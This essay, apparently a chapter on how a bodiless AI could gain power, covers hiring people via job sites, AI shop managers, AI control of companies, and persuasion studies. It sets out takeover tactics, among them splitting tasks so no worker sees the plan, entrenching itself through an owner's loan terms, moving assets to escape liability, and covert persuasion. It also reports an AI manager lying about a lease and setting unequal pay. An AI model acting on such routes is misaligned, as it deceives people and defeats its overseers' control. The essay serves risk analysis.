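An AI with no body can't carry a box, look round an office or shake a customer's hand, but if it has money, it can pay people to do these things. The news site Semafor describes an AI agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. AI safety campaigners have long warned that a system with no body could be dangerous because it can hire people.

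The person who delivered the beer knew what it was for, but in other cases the worker might not. Suppose an AI is setting up an office that its developer doesn't know about. It pays one person to view rooms and send photographs, another to take delivery of the desks, another to set up the computers and another to answer the phone. None of them knows that the jobs are connected, and each would do the same work for a new dental practice, so they have no reason to refuse or to report anything.

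This split-task argument suggests that hired labour would be much harder to guard than the materials for a pathogen, because an ordinary task such as delivering desks reveals little about the plan it serves. However, some steps are hard to disguise. For example, whoever signs a lease makes a commitment lasting years, and the landlord will want to know who that person is.

### A marketplace for AI agents

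RentAHuman.ai, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. Anyone can post a job through the web page, and software can post one directly. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers. According to Semafor, the site later had more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one offering $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington.

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 job postings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7 per cent) came through programmatic channels, which software can connect to directly. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the postings offered less than $10. At the median, $1 million would pay for 40,000 tasks.

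Workers had no reliable way to tell whether their employer was human. The site recorded the poster type as "human" for 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 that came from software. Posters could also change their display names, and one account used three. The descriptions covered only the immediate task, and Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a request to check an organisation's opening hours looks harmless however the answer will be used.

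Some of the jobs looked suspicious even on their own. The two researchers independently labelled every posting, compared their results and identified six kinds of abuse: account fraud, impersonation, information-gathering for possible attacks, social media manipulation, getting round login checks, and referral fraud. They then wrote seven simple screening rules based on keywords and numerical limits. The rules flagged 52 postings, or 17.2 per cent, with only one false alarm. The site did not appear to do any such screening.

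These results probably make screening look better than it is. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the same postings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. They also acknowledge that a careful poster could reword a request or divide a large job into small ones. Above all, the rules can only catch jobs that look suspicious on their own, and the four office jobs would all pass. To catch those, the site would have to connect the jobs and guess their purpose, which would be very hard if the AI used several accounts or sites.

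People have long been able to hire strangers for dubious tasks without explaining why. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research which found that about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, a site for human clients, involved abusive work.

### How much the postings prove

A job that arrives through a programmatic channel doesn't necessarily come from an AI acting by itself, because a person can write a short program to post jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and some postings included instructions to send results to an address that only a program on the poster's own computer could use. This is evidence that software posted the jobs, but a person may still have decided what to ask for.

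The most relevant case for misalignment is an account called "Cursor Agent", which shares its name with an AI coding tool. It posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. The researchers suggest that a coding assistant could hire people this way without its user realising, though they could not rule out a human behind the account. Even if the assistant did act alone, the jobs look like ordinary work.

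The study is also a single snapshot of a very new site, and 57 per cent of the postings came from launch week. Few of the jobs led to a hire. The paper gives conflicting figures for hiring, but its breakdown by channel shows that workers filled only about 1 per cent of the 12,049 places on offer, and less than half a per cent of those posted by software. Plenty of workers were willing, since the median posting attracted 29 applications.

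Some posters may have been getting work without paying for it. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no recorded hires. An AI that treated people like this might get a lot of cheap clicks but would be unlikely to keep a workforce.

About 92 per cent of the postings allowed remote work. The study shows that software can easily find people willing to take small jobs from an unknown employer, but it provides much less evidence that an AI can get them to finish a difficult job together.

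### An AI manager in San Francisco

Andon Labs, the company behind the vending-machine trials, has tested whether an AI can manage staff for months at a time. Its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 with an AI agent called Luna as its manager. Andon gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

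Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and commissioned a mural. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire, according to the trade outlet Blooloop. The employees did the physical work, such as restocking shelves and greeting customers. Customers could talk to Luna by picking up a telephone in the shop.

Luna made plenty of mistakes as a manager. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes muddled staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. The OECD's AI incident database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* adds that Luna falsely claimed to have signed the lease and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. According to the magazine *Success*, Luna also set women's pay $2 an hour lower than a man's. When security footage showed an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour,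 Luna changed the staff handbook.

Luna predicted that the shop would be profitable within three months, which Andon's founders doubted. The shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 over about five months, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Petersson, Andon's co-founder, blamed Luna's lenient management and poor business sense. But the shop was under little pressure to sell. An employee told the news site Axios in April, in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, that the rent and running costs were covered for three years and that the staff weren't pushing sales.

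In August, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon believes this was the first time an AI boss had decided to dismiss a human employee. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna's own policy required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal for further lateness. Luna gave informal warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of the policy and took no formal action for months.

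Andon's staff eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was right for the job. Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting, as Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports. It was then too quick to choose a replacement. It recommended a candidate who had already missed an interview and may not have been qualified, according to Barmann (2026) in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*.

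These failures may soon be outdated. When Andon replayed the dismissal with other AI models, the most advanced ones reached the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones hesitated more. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5.2.

### The work that people still did

People took every step that carried legal weight. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease and legally employed the staff, whose pay was guaranteed. Its employees reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss the worker and carried it out. Luna had suggested that a person break the news, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026).

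Luna also had less authority over the staff than its title implied. Barmann writes that the employee who was later dismissed asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna approved the purchase and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Another worker told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". Some staff disliked the arrangement much more, and Ynetnews quotes descriptions of the AI boss as "nauseating" and "disgusting".

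Everyone who worked at Andon Market could learn who their real employer was, and they had a company to complain to if something went wrong, so the shop is poor evidence about whether people would work for an AI with no person or company behind it. It also doesn't show that an AI would need a whole company's knowing support, since one person willing to sign documents might be enough.

Andon has run a similar experiment at a café in Stockholm, with an AI manager called Mona. Mona advertised for a barista, read the applications, held phone interviews and made an offer, and Petersson says the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, as Lichtenberg reports. Mona was worse at ordering supplies. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of Mona buying 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the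 high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

Mona also applied to the police for permission to put seats outside. It could do this by itself because the police website did not require BankID, a Swedish form of electronic identification. With an identity check, Mona would have needed a person to apply on its behalf. The police sent back its first application, which included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen, for revision, but Mona eventually got permission. Willison thinks such experiments are unethical unless a human checks what the AI sends out, because the police and the café's suppliers never agreed to spend time on its mistakes.

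### Whether piecework could support a large plan

Hiring someone to count pigeons is very different from running a project that could change who holds power. A large project usually needs some people who will stay when the work becomes difficult or risky, understand its purpose well enough to deal with surprises, and keep quiet about it if it is secret. Someone paid $25 for an afternoon's work has little reason to do any of this.

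The baristas could correct Mona about the eggs because they knew they were working in a café and what it could cook. A stranger hired only to receive 120 eggs and leave them at an address would have done so, and nobody would have noticed the mistake. Splitting a plan among people who don't understand it hides it from those who might report it, but also from those who might correct its mistakes. A more secretive AI therefore has to get more right by itself, which neither Mona nor Luna could have done.

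Secrecy also gets harder as the workforce grows. Suppose each worker has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance each year (an invented figure) of realising what is going on and reporting it. The chance of at least one report in a year is then about 10 per cent with 100 workers, 63 per cent with 1,000, and over 99 per cent with 5,000. Dividing the work more finely would lower each worker's chance of finding out, but it would usually require more workers. A report might also achieve nothing, because the police are unlikely to investigate activity that looks harmless, such as an unusual delivery of desks.

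Workers can sometimes piece together a secret from the part they see. The blood-testing company Theranos kept its teams apart and discouraged them from sharing information. Junior laboratory employees still worked out that the tests were unreliable, and told regulators and a journalist.

Ordinary firms organize thousands of people who know very little about the whole operation. A warehouse worker may not know what is in the boxes, who owns the company or why it is opening a branch in another city. The worker does the job for the wages, and a manager coordinates everyone's work. Even secret projects can work like this. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making.

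The Manhattan Project did need people at its centre who understood it, and one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. An AI might avoid this danger by doing the central work itself and using copies of itself as managers. Its human workers would then need to be no more loyal than warehouse workers. However, the copies would have to remember the plan and keep to it for years, and Luna forgot its own attendance policy within months.

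The comparison with firms answers part of the objection, because it shows that large numbers of people can work towards a goal they don't know about. An AI would not need a workforce devoted to its cause. But employees of a firm usually know who employs them, expect to be paid next month, and can go to court if they aren't. Workers on the Manhattan Project knew that they were helping their government in a war. In both cases, people accepted not knowing the purpose partly because they trusted their employer, and an AI hiring through an anonymous account on a job site would struggle to earn that trust.

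Some tasks also remain alarming however finely an AI divides them. An AI could not disguise the arrest of a judge as routine work, and a coup needs many helpers who know roughly what they are taking part in. Piecework is better suited to the earlier, lawful-looking stages of a plan, such as setting up offices or gathering information. For work that takes years and a stable staff, an AI would probably do better to control a real company, which could hire people openly on ordinary contracts.

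## Owning and controlling companies

Unlike an anonymous account on a job site, a company can credibly promise its workers next month's pay. It can also sign a long lease, borrow money and keep operating when a manager leaves. Most people who deal with it never ask who makes its decisions.

### What a company gives its controller

A company is a legal entity with rights of its own, and whoever controls it can use them. Suppose an AI controls a haulage firm called Elmwood Freight. A landlord who would never rent a warehouse to an AI may rent it to Elmwood. Money is also safer in the firm's account than in a helper's personal account, because a helper who emptied the firm's account would be stealing. If a customer doesn't pay, Elmwood can go to court, which the AI could not do in its own right.

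*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) lists other rights that US companies have, namely privacy, legal representation, freedom from unreasonable searches, free speech and the right to spend money on political campaigns. LoPucki, a law professor, uses "algorithmic entity" for a company or similar body with no human controller. A program would benefit mainly from the company's identity, because people could do business with the company without learning that a program ran it.

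Public debate about AI and the law mostly concerns whether an AI should be a legal person, meaning something with rights and duties of its own. Legal persons need not be human. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. People have to exercise those rights on the river's behalf. An AI in charge of Elmwood would have no rights of its own but could use all of the company's. Denying personhood to every AI would therefore change nothing at Elmwood.

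An AI also does not need to own a company to control it. Owners receive the profits and can replace the managers, but many leave the decisions to someone else. One company can also own another, so an AI might run a long chain of firms. Normally, a human at the top of the chain could dismiss the AI, but Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law allows a company with no such person.

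### A company with no human members

Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, starts from the limited liability company, or LLC, a very common type of US business. An LLC has "members" instead of shareholders, and they settle almost everything about how it works in a private contract, the operating agreement. The method has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
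2. The operating agreement commits the company to act on the output of a particular program. This is less strange than it sounds, since some businesses already pay their owners by formulas that only software works out.
3. The agreement also provides that the company will continue if it has no members.
4. The member resigns.

Nobody is then left with the power to amend the agreement, and the program governs the company. Bayern calls the result a zero-member LLC.

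Only the third step needs legal support. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But this is a default rule that the operating agreement can change. New York's statute allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets.

Lawyers who hear this argument tend to resist it. Some expect a court to call the result absurd, or to hold that legislators never meant to give software such powers. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) also lists among the objections judges' fear of robots taking over the world and the view that law exists to promote human rights.

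Bayern replies that legislatures are moving the other way. Vermont, for example, has passed a law allowing an LLC to use blockchain technology for all its governance. Bayern also doubts that anyone would be in a position to object. Suppose a woman sells her house to an LLC that a robot controls. The LLC doesn't have to show her its operating agreement, so she may never find out. If she does, it is hard to see why a court should return the house to her when she has received a fair price.

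Another reply is that courts would struggle to explain why an LLC with no members is unlawful when similar companies are lawful. Everyone accepts that an LLC may have a single member, who might never interfere with the software. An LLC could also have thousands of members who can act only if they all agree, which in practice means never. Finally, US courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal organisation, so one permissive state might be enough.

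The house sale example is less persuasive than the rest because it considers only a private dispute, and state officials can go to court too. Delaware's attorney general, for instance, can ask a judge to cancel an LLC that has abused its legal powers. An empty company would also need a bank, and the bank would want to know who controlled it. Finally, the argument rests on Bayern's reading of the statutes, not on a court ruling.

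The point about drawing lines matters more for AI takeover, because it shows that an AI would gain little from a company with no members. A company whose only member is one cooperative person could run in much the same way, and nobody disputes that such a company is legal.

### Why control by software would be hard to regulate

LoPucki builds on Bayern's work and gives four reasons why governments would find it hard to keep programs out of companies:

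- **Many legal forms would do.** A program can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of legal entity in most countries, so closing the LLC route would leave others open.
- **Companies can move.** An entity can quickly and easily transfer to another legal system if its home state tightens the rules.
- **Governments don't know who is in control.** US states in particular register companies without being able to find out who runs them, so they can't pick out the ones that a program runs.
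- **States compete for registrations.** A state that banned control by software could lose business to one that did not.

This last reason has some force because taxes and fees from companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware.

Congress tried to reduce the secrecy in 2021 by requiring most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Even a complete register would list people, so an AI that worked through one of them might not appear in it.

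LoPucki was less accurate about software than about law. According to LoPucki, most commentators in 2018 believed that programs as sophisticated as those that had beaten the best human chess and Go players could run profitable businesses. In 2025, much more capable systems were still losing money running office vending machines.

LoPucki also expects algorithmic entities to prosper first in crime, because nobody can arrest or imprison them. That may be right for a program whose goal is quick money. But a criminal firm attracts police, so an AI seeking lasting control would have good reason to run Elmwood legally for as long as it could.

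### Manfred and its company

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed its own company. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, described this as the first time an AI agent had started and completed an incorporation by itself, according to TradeBytes' *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto* (2026). Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian contract* cites a CoinDesk report that Manfred had also obtained a federal tax number and held an insured US bank account and a crypto wallet. According to JBizNews, the company is in Ohio, and Manfred could already trade more than 30 cryptocurrencies.

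People did more of this than the announcement suggests. Conder developed ClawBank, which supplied the tools. Under US rules, an application for a federal tax number generally has to name a real person responsible for the company, and a bank has to check who owns or controls a new business customer. Manfred may have filled in every form, but somebody presumably provided a name and an identity document.

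People also chose Manfred's purpose. Its manifesto includes a boast about liberating uploaded lobsters, a joke from Charles Stross's science-fiction novel *Accelerando*, whose hero is called Manfred, so the agent's talk of ambition is poor evidence that it has any. In a later demonstration, ClawBank had two agents negotiate a contract with each other. Conder told them to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, and the agents chose the deal, which was for a logo.

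Other firms sell the same convenience to the public. The Miami Herald reports that Meow, a San Francisco start-up, lets an AI agent form a company, get a tax number, open a business account, issue cards and send payments from one typed instruction. Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* advertises the service to founders living abroad and mentions support for the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands and Panama, among other places.

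The customer still owns the company. *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, a page by Meow's investor Archetype, predicts that the US central bank will not recognise AI agents as financial actors any time soon. Instead, the agent runs the customer's account within spending limits the customer sets. It might create a card with a $500 monthly limit, or wire $12,000 to a supplier.

Services like this make it easier for owners to lose track of which companies they own. Someone who types a sentence asking an agent to form a company, instead of filling in the forms themselves, might not notice if the agent formed two. Spending limits would help, but only if the owner sets them low and reads the statements.

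Even if the identity checks in these services work as banks intend, they establish only that the customer is real and can answer for the account, not who decides where the money goes.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Some states have responded by declaring that an AI cannot be a legal person. Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review. By June 2026, legislators in at least nine states had introduced or passed one. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved its version 94 to 2 in March. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that seeks legal rights for animals, is challenging the Utah law in court.

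Legislators seem more worried about how companies behave than about AI systems seizing power. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop firms from blaming accidents on their software. In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost objects that the laws have no expiry date and no procedure for review if the science of AI consciousness changes. His criticism is about what people might owe AI systems, so it has little bearing on whether the laws would stop an AI from running a company.

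The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, goes further. It would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, and any such appointment would have no legal effect. Everything an AI earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The owner or user who directed the AI would be responsible for any harm it caused, and owners would have to supervise any system that could foreseeably affect people's welfare, property or safety. A victim could also seek compensation from a parent company that had underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages.

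The bill was still pending in June 2026 and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislative session ends in December. If it became law, Manfred could not hold office in its own Ohio company, and the company's assets might belong to whoever operated Manfred.

### Delaware's supervised trial

Delaware may take almost the opposite approach. Nearly 2.3 million businesses have their legal home in the state (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*), so its choices matter well beyond its borders. State officials have proposed a new type of business, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), whose legally recognised manager would be an AI agent. The proposal was still a draft in mid-November 2026, and Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to introduce it in 2027.

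The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (June 2026), would require each AIC to have exactly one member, either a human or a Delaware company. The member would have to put in enough cash to meet a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and top it up when necessary. The AI would run the business and keep a signed record of every action it took. It could pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

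The company would have to put "AIC" or the full phrase in its name. Before dealing with anyone, it would have to disclose that it was part of a temporary test and that Delaware did not endorse it, and explain where to complain. It could test its product only on other organisations, because the draft's definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals.

A committee including the Secretary of State, the attorney general and the chief justice would decide which companies to admit. Every applicant would have to swear that it could shut down its AI agent. An official could demand a company's records at any time, suspend its test immediately, or order the company to dissolve. Each test could last at most 24 months, and the whole programme would end after 30 months.

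The draft also rules out Bayern's empty company, at least for AICs. An AIC dissolves if it has no member, and its operating agreement can't change that. One AIC also can't be the member of another. Only the member can sue to enforce the company's rights, although the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits.

In return, the member gets protection from the company's debts, except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking, or business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called this protection too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In October, James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan and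 warned that Congress might restrict such schemes.

The extent of the shield is unclear. Suppose an AIC with $200,000 causes an accident and owes the victims $5 million. Under one clause, the member is not liable for the AI's conduct if the company had enough capital at the time. Other clauses require the member to keep the company's assets above its debts, and a creditor can enforce that duty. The victims might get $200,000 or the full $5 million, depending on how a court reconciled the clauses.

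### A company with a compliant owner

Suppose that Elmwood Freight belongs to Ruth, a retired engineer who is its only member and only officer. An AI system chooses the routes, sets the prices and drafts the contracts, and Ruth signs whatever it recommends because its advice has made her rich. She is not hiding anything, and she thinks she is in charge.

The personhood laws would not affect Elmwood, because Ruth owns the company, the company owns the trucks, and nobody is claiming that the AI owns anything. Ohio's ban on AI managers would not apply either, because the AI has no title and on paper is just software that Ruth uses.

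Ohio's liability rules would be a stronger check. If one of the AI's decisions injured somebody, Ruth might have to pay damages, and a court could treat her failure to supervise as negligence. That gives her a reason to read what she signs. But a lawsuit requires someone who has been harmed, and an AI patiently building a lawful business might not harm anyone for years.

Delaware's scheme would work better if Elmwood were an AIC. Even if Ruth never looked at the records, an official could, and could suspend the company without her permission. But Elmwood has no reason to apply. Ruth can form an ordinary LLC, which already limits her liability and doesn't require her to log the AI's decisions or warn her customers about the AI. A misaligned AI would presumably advise her to form an LLC.

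Identity checks wouldn't help much, because Ruth would pass them honestly. People willing to put their names to a company are also easy to find, whereas a physical chokepoint depends on a scarce material. In the 1990s, the few hundred residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held thousands of company directorships, mostly for businesses that other people ran.

To detect the AI's control, a rule would have to examine who makes the firm's decisions instead of whose names are listed. Regulators might ask Ruth to explain a large purchase in her own words, or to run the firm for a week without the software. An AI could prepare her for the interview, but the week without it would be much harder to fake. No state in this comparison requires any such test. A test like this would also flag many harmless firms whose owners have come to depend on their software.

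Ruth is also the AI's greatest weakness, because she can dismiss it at any time, sell the company or leave it to a nephew who distrusts computers. Bayern suggests that a contract could stop a sole member from changing the operating agreement. The AI could also protect its position through ordinary loan terms. Some loans fall due when a company changes hands or loses a key manager. If Ruth signed a $10 million loan for Elmwood on such terms, probably on the AI's advice, she might find the AI too expensive to remove.

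### Whether legal form makes AI accountable

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who founded the AI compliance firm Norm Ai, argue that a recognised form of company for AI agents would make them easier to control (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*). The company could be held responsible and made to pay damages, officials could trace what the agent did, and a victim would know whom to sue. They add that AI agents will do business anyway, and that without a lawful home in the United States they will do it offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

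Both have an interest in the outcome. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that one would help run the scheme and the other's firm is helping to build it. Patibanda-Sanchez has told Delaware's AI Commission that a new type of company could bring in a lot of revenue. This is the competition for registrations that LoPucki warned about, although the draft is considerably stricter than the rules for an ordinary LLC.

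The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have a related proposal, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The proposal addresses the difficulty of identifying which AI caused a harm, since a program can copy itself, share a job among hundreds of copies, or disappear. If AI agents had to act through A-corps, a victim could sue the corporation without identifying the copy responsible. The systems running an A-corp would also have a reason to keep out systems with different goals, because those systems might waste the corporation's money.

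LoPucki thinks legal form would do the opposite, by giving an AI an identity to hide behind while it accumulates wealth. The two sides are partly describing different kinds of company. An AIC must disclose what it is to everyone it deals with, whereas LoPucki has in mind an anonymous LLC whose customers don't know an AI controls it. Mandatory disclosure makes a company's AI easier to find, but an AI that wants to hide will choose a kind of company that doesn't have to disclose.

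The offshore argument has a similar weakness. It is a good reason to offer honest firms a lawful option, but an AI that wanted to avoid supervision could still go abroad after Delaware opened its trial.

The prospect of damages also deters an AI only if it has something to lose. Suppose an A-corp worth $10 million could gain $3 million by fraud, with a 30 per cent chance of getting caught and losing both the company and the gain. The expected gain is $2.1 million and the expected loss is $3 million, so an AI that cared only about money would stay honest. But if it first moved $8 million to a second company it controlled, by paying for "consulting", the expected loss would fall to $600,000 and the fraud would be worth committing. Courts can sometimes reverse payments like this, but they would have to discover that the same AI was behind both companies.

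The threat of a lawsuit would do even less to deter an AI that was close to gaining lasting control. Legal accountability therefore seems most useful against ordinary misconduct by AI systems that expect to stay in business.

Delaware's trial could still be valuable because it would produce detailed records of how AI-run companies behave over many months. The draft exempts many of these records from Delaware's freedom of information law, so the public would see little of this. The committee would, however, have to publish a final report.

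Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move AICs into permanent state law if the trial goes well. Companies with an AI in charge might then become so common that customers and banks would stop noticing the label. Each would still need a member with the power to close it down, so the AI would have to persuade that person not to do so in order to keep control of the company.

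## Persuading people

Each route so far depends on someone agreeing to something. A supplier has to accept an order, a stranger has to take a job, and Ruth has to keep signing what Elmwood Freight's AI gives her. An unusually persuasive AI would find all of this easier, and it could also win over voters and officials it had no way to pay.

Suppose the AI wants Ruth to sign the $10 million loan. If it gives her honest forecasts and lets her weigh them, it is persuading her. If it waits until a rival's success has frightened her and then presses her to decide that night, it is manipulating her, because it is bypassing her judgement. If it tells her a competitor is about to buy the warehouse when no such competitor exists, it is deceiving her.

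Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly limits persuasion to giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, prefers a wider meaning that includes deception, building relationships and inventing new ideologies. The wider meaning suits a misaligned AI better, since nothing would confine it to honest argument. But most experiments measure only how one written conversation changes a person's opinion.

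### How a persuasion experiment works

Each participant rates their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to talk with a persuader or to join a control group, whose members chat about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

The control group accounts for the drift in people's answers when someone asks them the same question twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups start at an average of 40, the persuaded group ends at 54 and the control group ends at 41. The effect is then 13 percentage points (pp). That average could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that a quarter of them moved by 52 and the rest didn't move. When the outcome is a yes-or-no choice, such as signing a petition, 1 pp means one person in a hundred.

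### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the experiments on political opinions, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

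The AI models moved opinion by about 13 percentage points, more than any group of people did, even though the elite debaters chose which policies everyone would argue about. These debaters, who included four world champions, also got about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
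| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on which group the person came from.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They invited 43 of the debaters back and gave them a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters made about 50% more claims, but their results improved by only 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

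Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length worked much better, reducing its lead over the coached debaters to zero. Normally the AI replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54.

### Where the advantage comes from

The speed result suggests that the AI was more persuasive because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants who talked to the slowed AI also thought its arguments were weaker and felt that they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

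This explanation is fairly ordinary and doesn't require the AI to have any special insight into a person's weaknesses. It is incomplete, because the limits changed both speed and length, and we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. It's also unclear why more claims help. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument a particular person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

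An earlier study that Hackenburg led, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had similar results. Nearly 77,000 people each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive conversations were dense with information, and tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a single message it had written. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

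People seem to be poor at noticing the inaccuracies. In the 2026 experiments, false claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could shift belief substantially in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories, but a misaligned AI would not have to follow such an instruction.

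If the AI's advantage comes from making more claims, it would lose much of that advantage where the listener or the medium limits how much it can say. A minister who reads only one-page memos won't read 37 claims in 15 minutes, and an AI on the telephone can't usefully speak much faster than a person. However, even the slowed AI did as well as coached champions, who are rare, and an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once.

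### From opinions to actions

People can agree with an AI without doing anything for it. In a separate study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. A short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 percentage points in the second.

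The conversations that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Using many facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Mixing all the techniques, including asking people to plan when they would act and starting with small commitments, raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but it got signatures mostly from people who already did.

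This second effect may be more useful to an AI seeking power. If the AI could find people who already half agreed with its aims and get them to act, it would not need to convert its opponents. Many political movements grow this way.

How far people will go is much less certain. Participants in the study could also click on a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the cause, and the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average. Even that small effect depended largely on one petition about child poverty. Signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, but somebody who hid a server or lied to an employer could lose their job.

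In the test against professional canvassers, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and about 21 pence more after talking to the AI. The AI's effect was over three times as large, even though the firm had worked on that cause for years. But this test has a similar limit, as Linch objects that choices about fractions of a pound may not be good evidence about real donations. The experiment also didn't include a slowed AI, so volume may not explain the AI's advantage here.

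### Persuasion that people don't notice

In all these experiments the AI argued its case openly. A misaligned system might instead slip its arguments into conversations about other things, so that people didn't realise it was trying to persuade them.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points.

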